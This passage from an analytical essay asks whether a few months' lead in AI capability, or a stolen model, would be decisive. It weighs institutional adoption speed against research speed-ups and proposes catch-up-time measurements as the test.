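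Another objection is that organisations may take too long to use the extra capability for a short lead to matter much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of its effects on society to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by capability. A hospital or an army has to retrain people, change its procedures and decide whom to hold responsible before it gets much from a better model. If a country needs three years to put a model to full use, getting it a few months earlier may make little difference to its economy.

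This lowers the value of a month saved (v in the earlier formula) without changing how many months theft saves. The argument is most convincing for economic growth and large institutions. It is least convincing for an AI laboratory, whose staff already work with models and can switch to a better one quickly. A small hacking unit could probably switch quickly too. A short lead could therefore matter a good deal in research and spying while hardly affecting the rest of the economy.

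### How to tell if short leads have become decisive

The most direct test is to measure how long a follower a few months behind takes to match the best model the leader had on a given date. If research speed-ups have made short leads valuable, this catch-up time should become much longer than the lead. On the Progress Index, Moonshot closed a 95-day gap in about 100 days between July and November 2026, while Anthropic was apparently improving its models at twice its old pace. At half Anthropic's speed, Moonshot would have needed about 190 days, so it evidently sped up too, at least on the skills that index measures. Forecasts based on Epoch AI's index imply a catch-up speed of 0.6 to 0.7, at which a three-month lead would take four or five months to close.

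Short leads have become decisive if followers three months behind repeatedly need a year or more to match a fixed model on both private and public tests, and if the leader uses that time to gain something the followers can't later undo. That could be a lasting military advantage, but not just a few months of higher sales. To check this for unreleased models, outsiders would need the developer to disclose when it first had each level of ability.

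Published models can show what a thief would gain, because when a developer releases the weights of a model that is good at AI research, every other laboratory gets much the same thing as a thief would. If laboratories that had been far behind then sped up several times over within a few months, Aschenbrenner's fear would look well founded. If only those with plenty of chips sped up, a stolen model would be much less useful to a rival short of chips.
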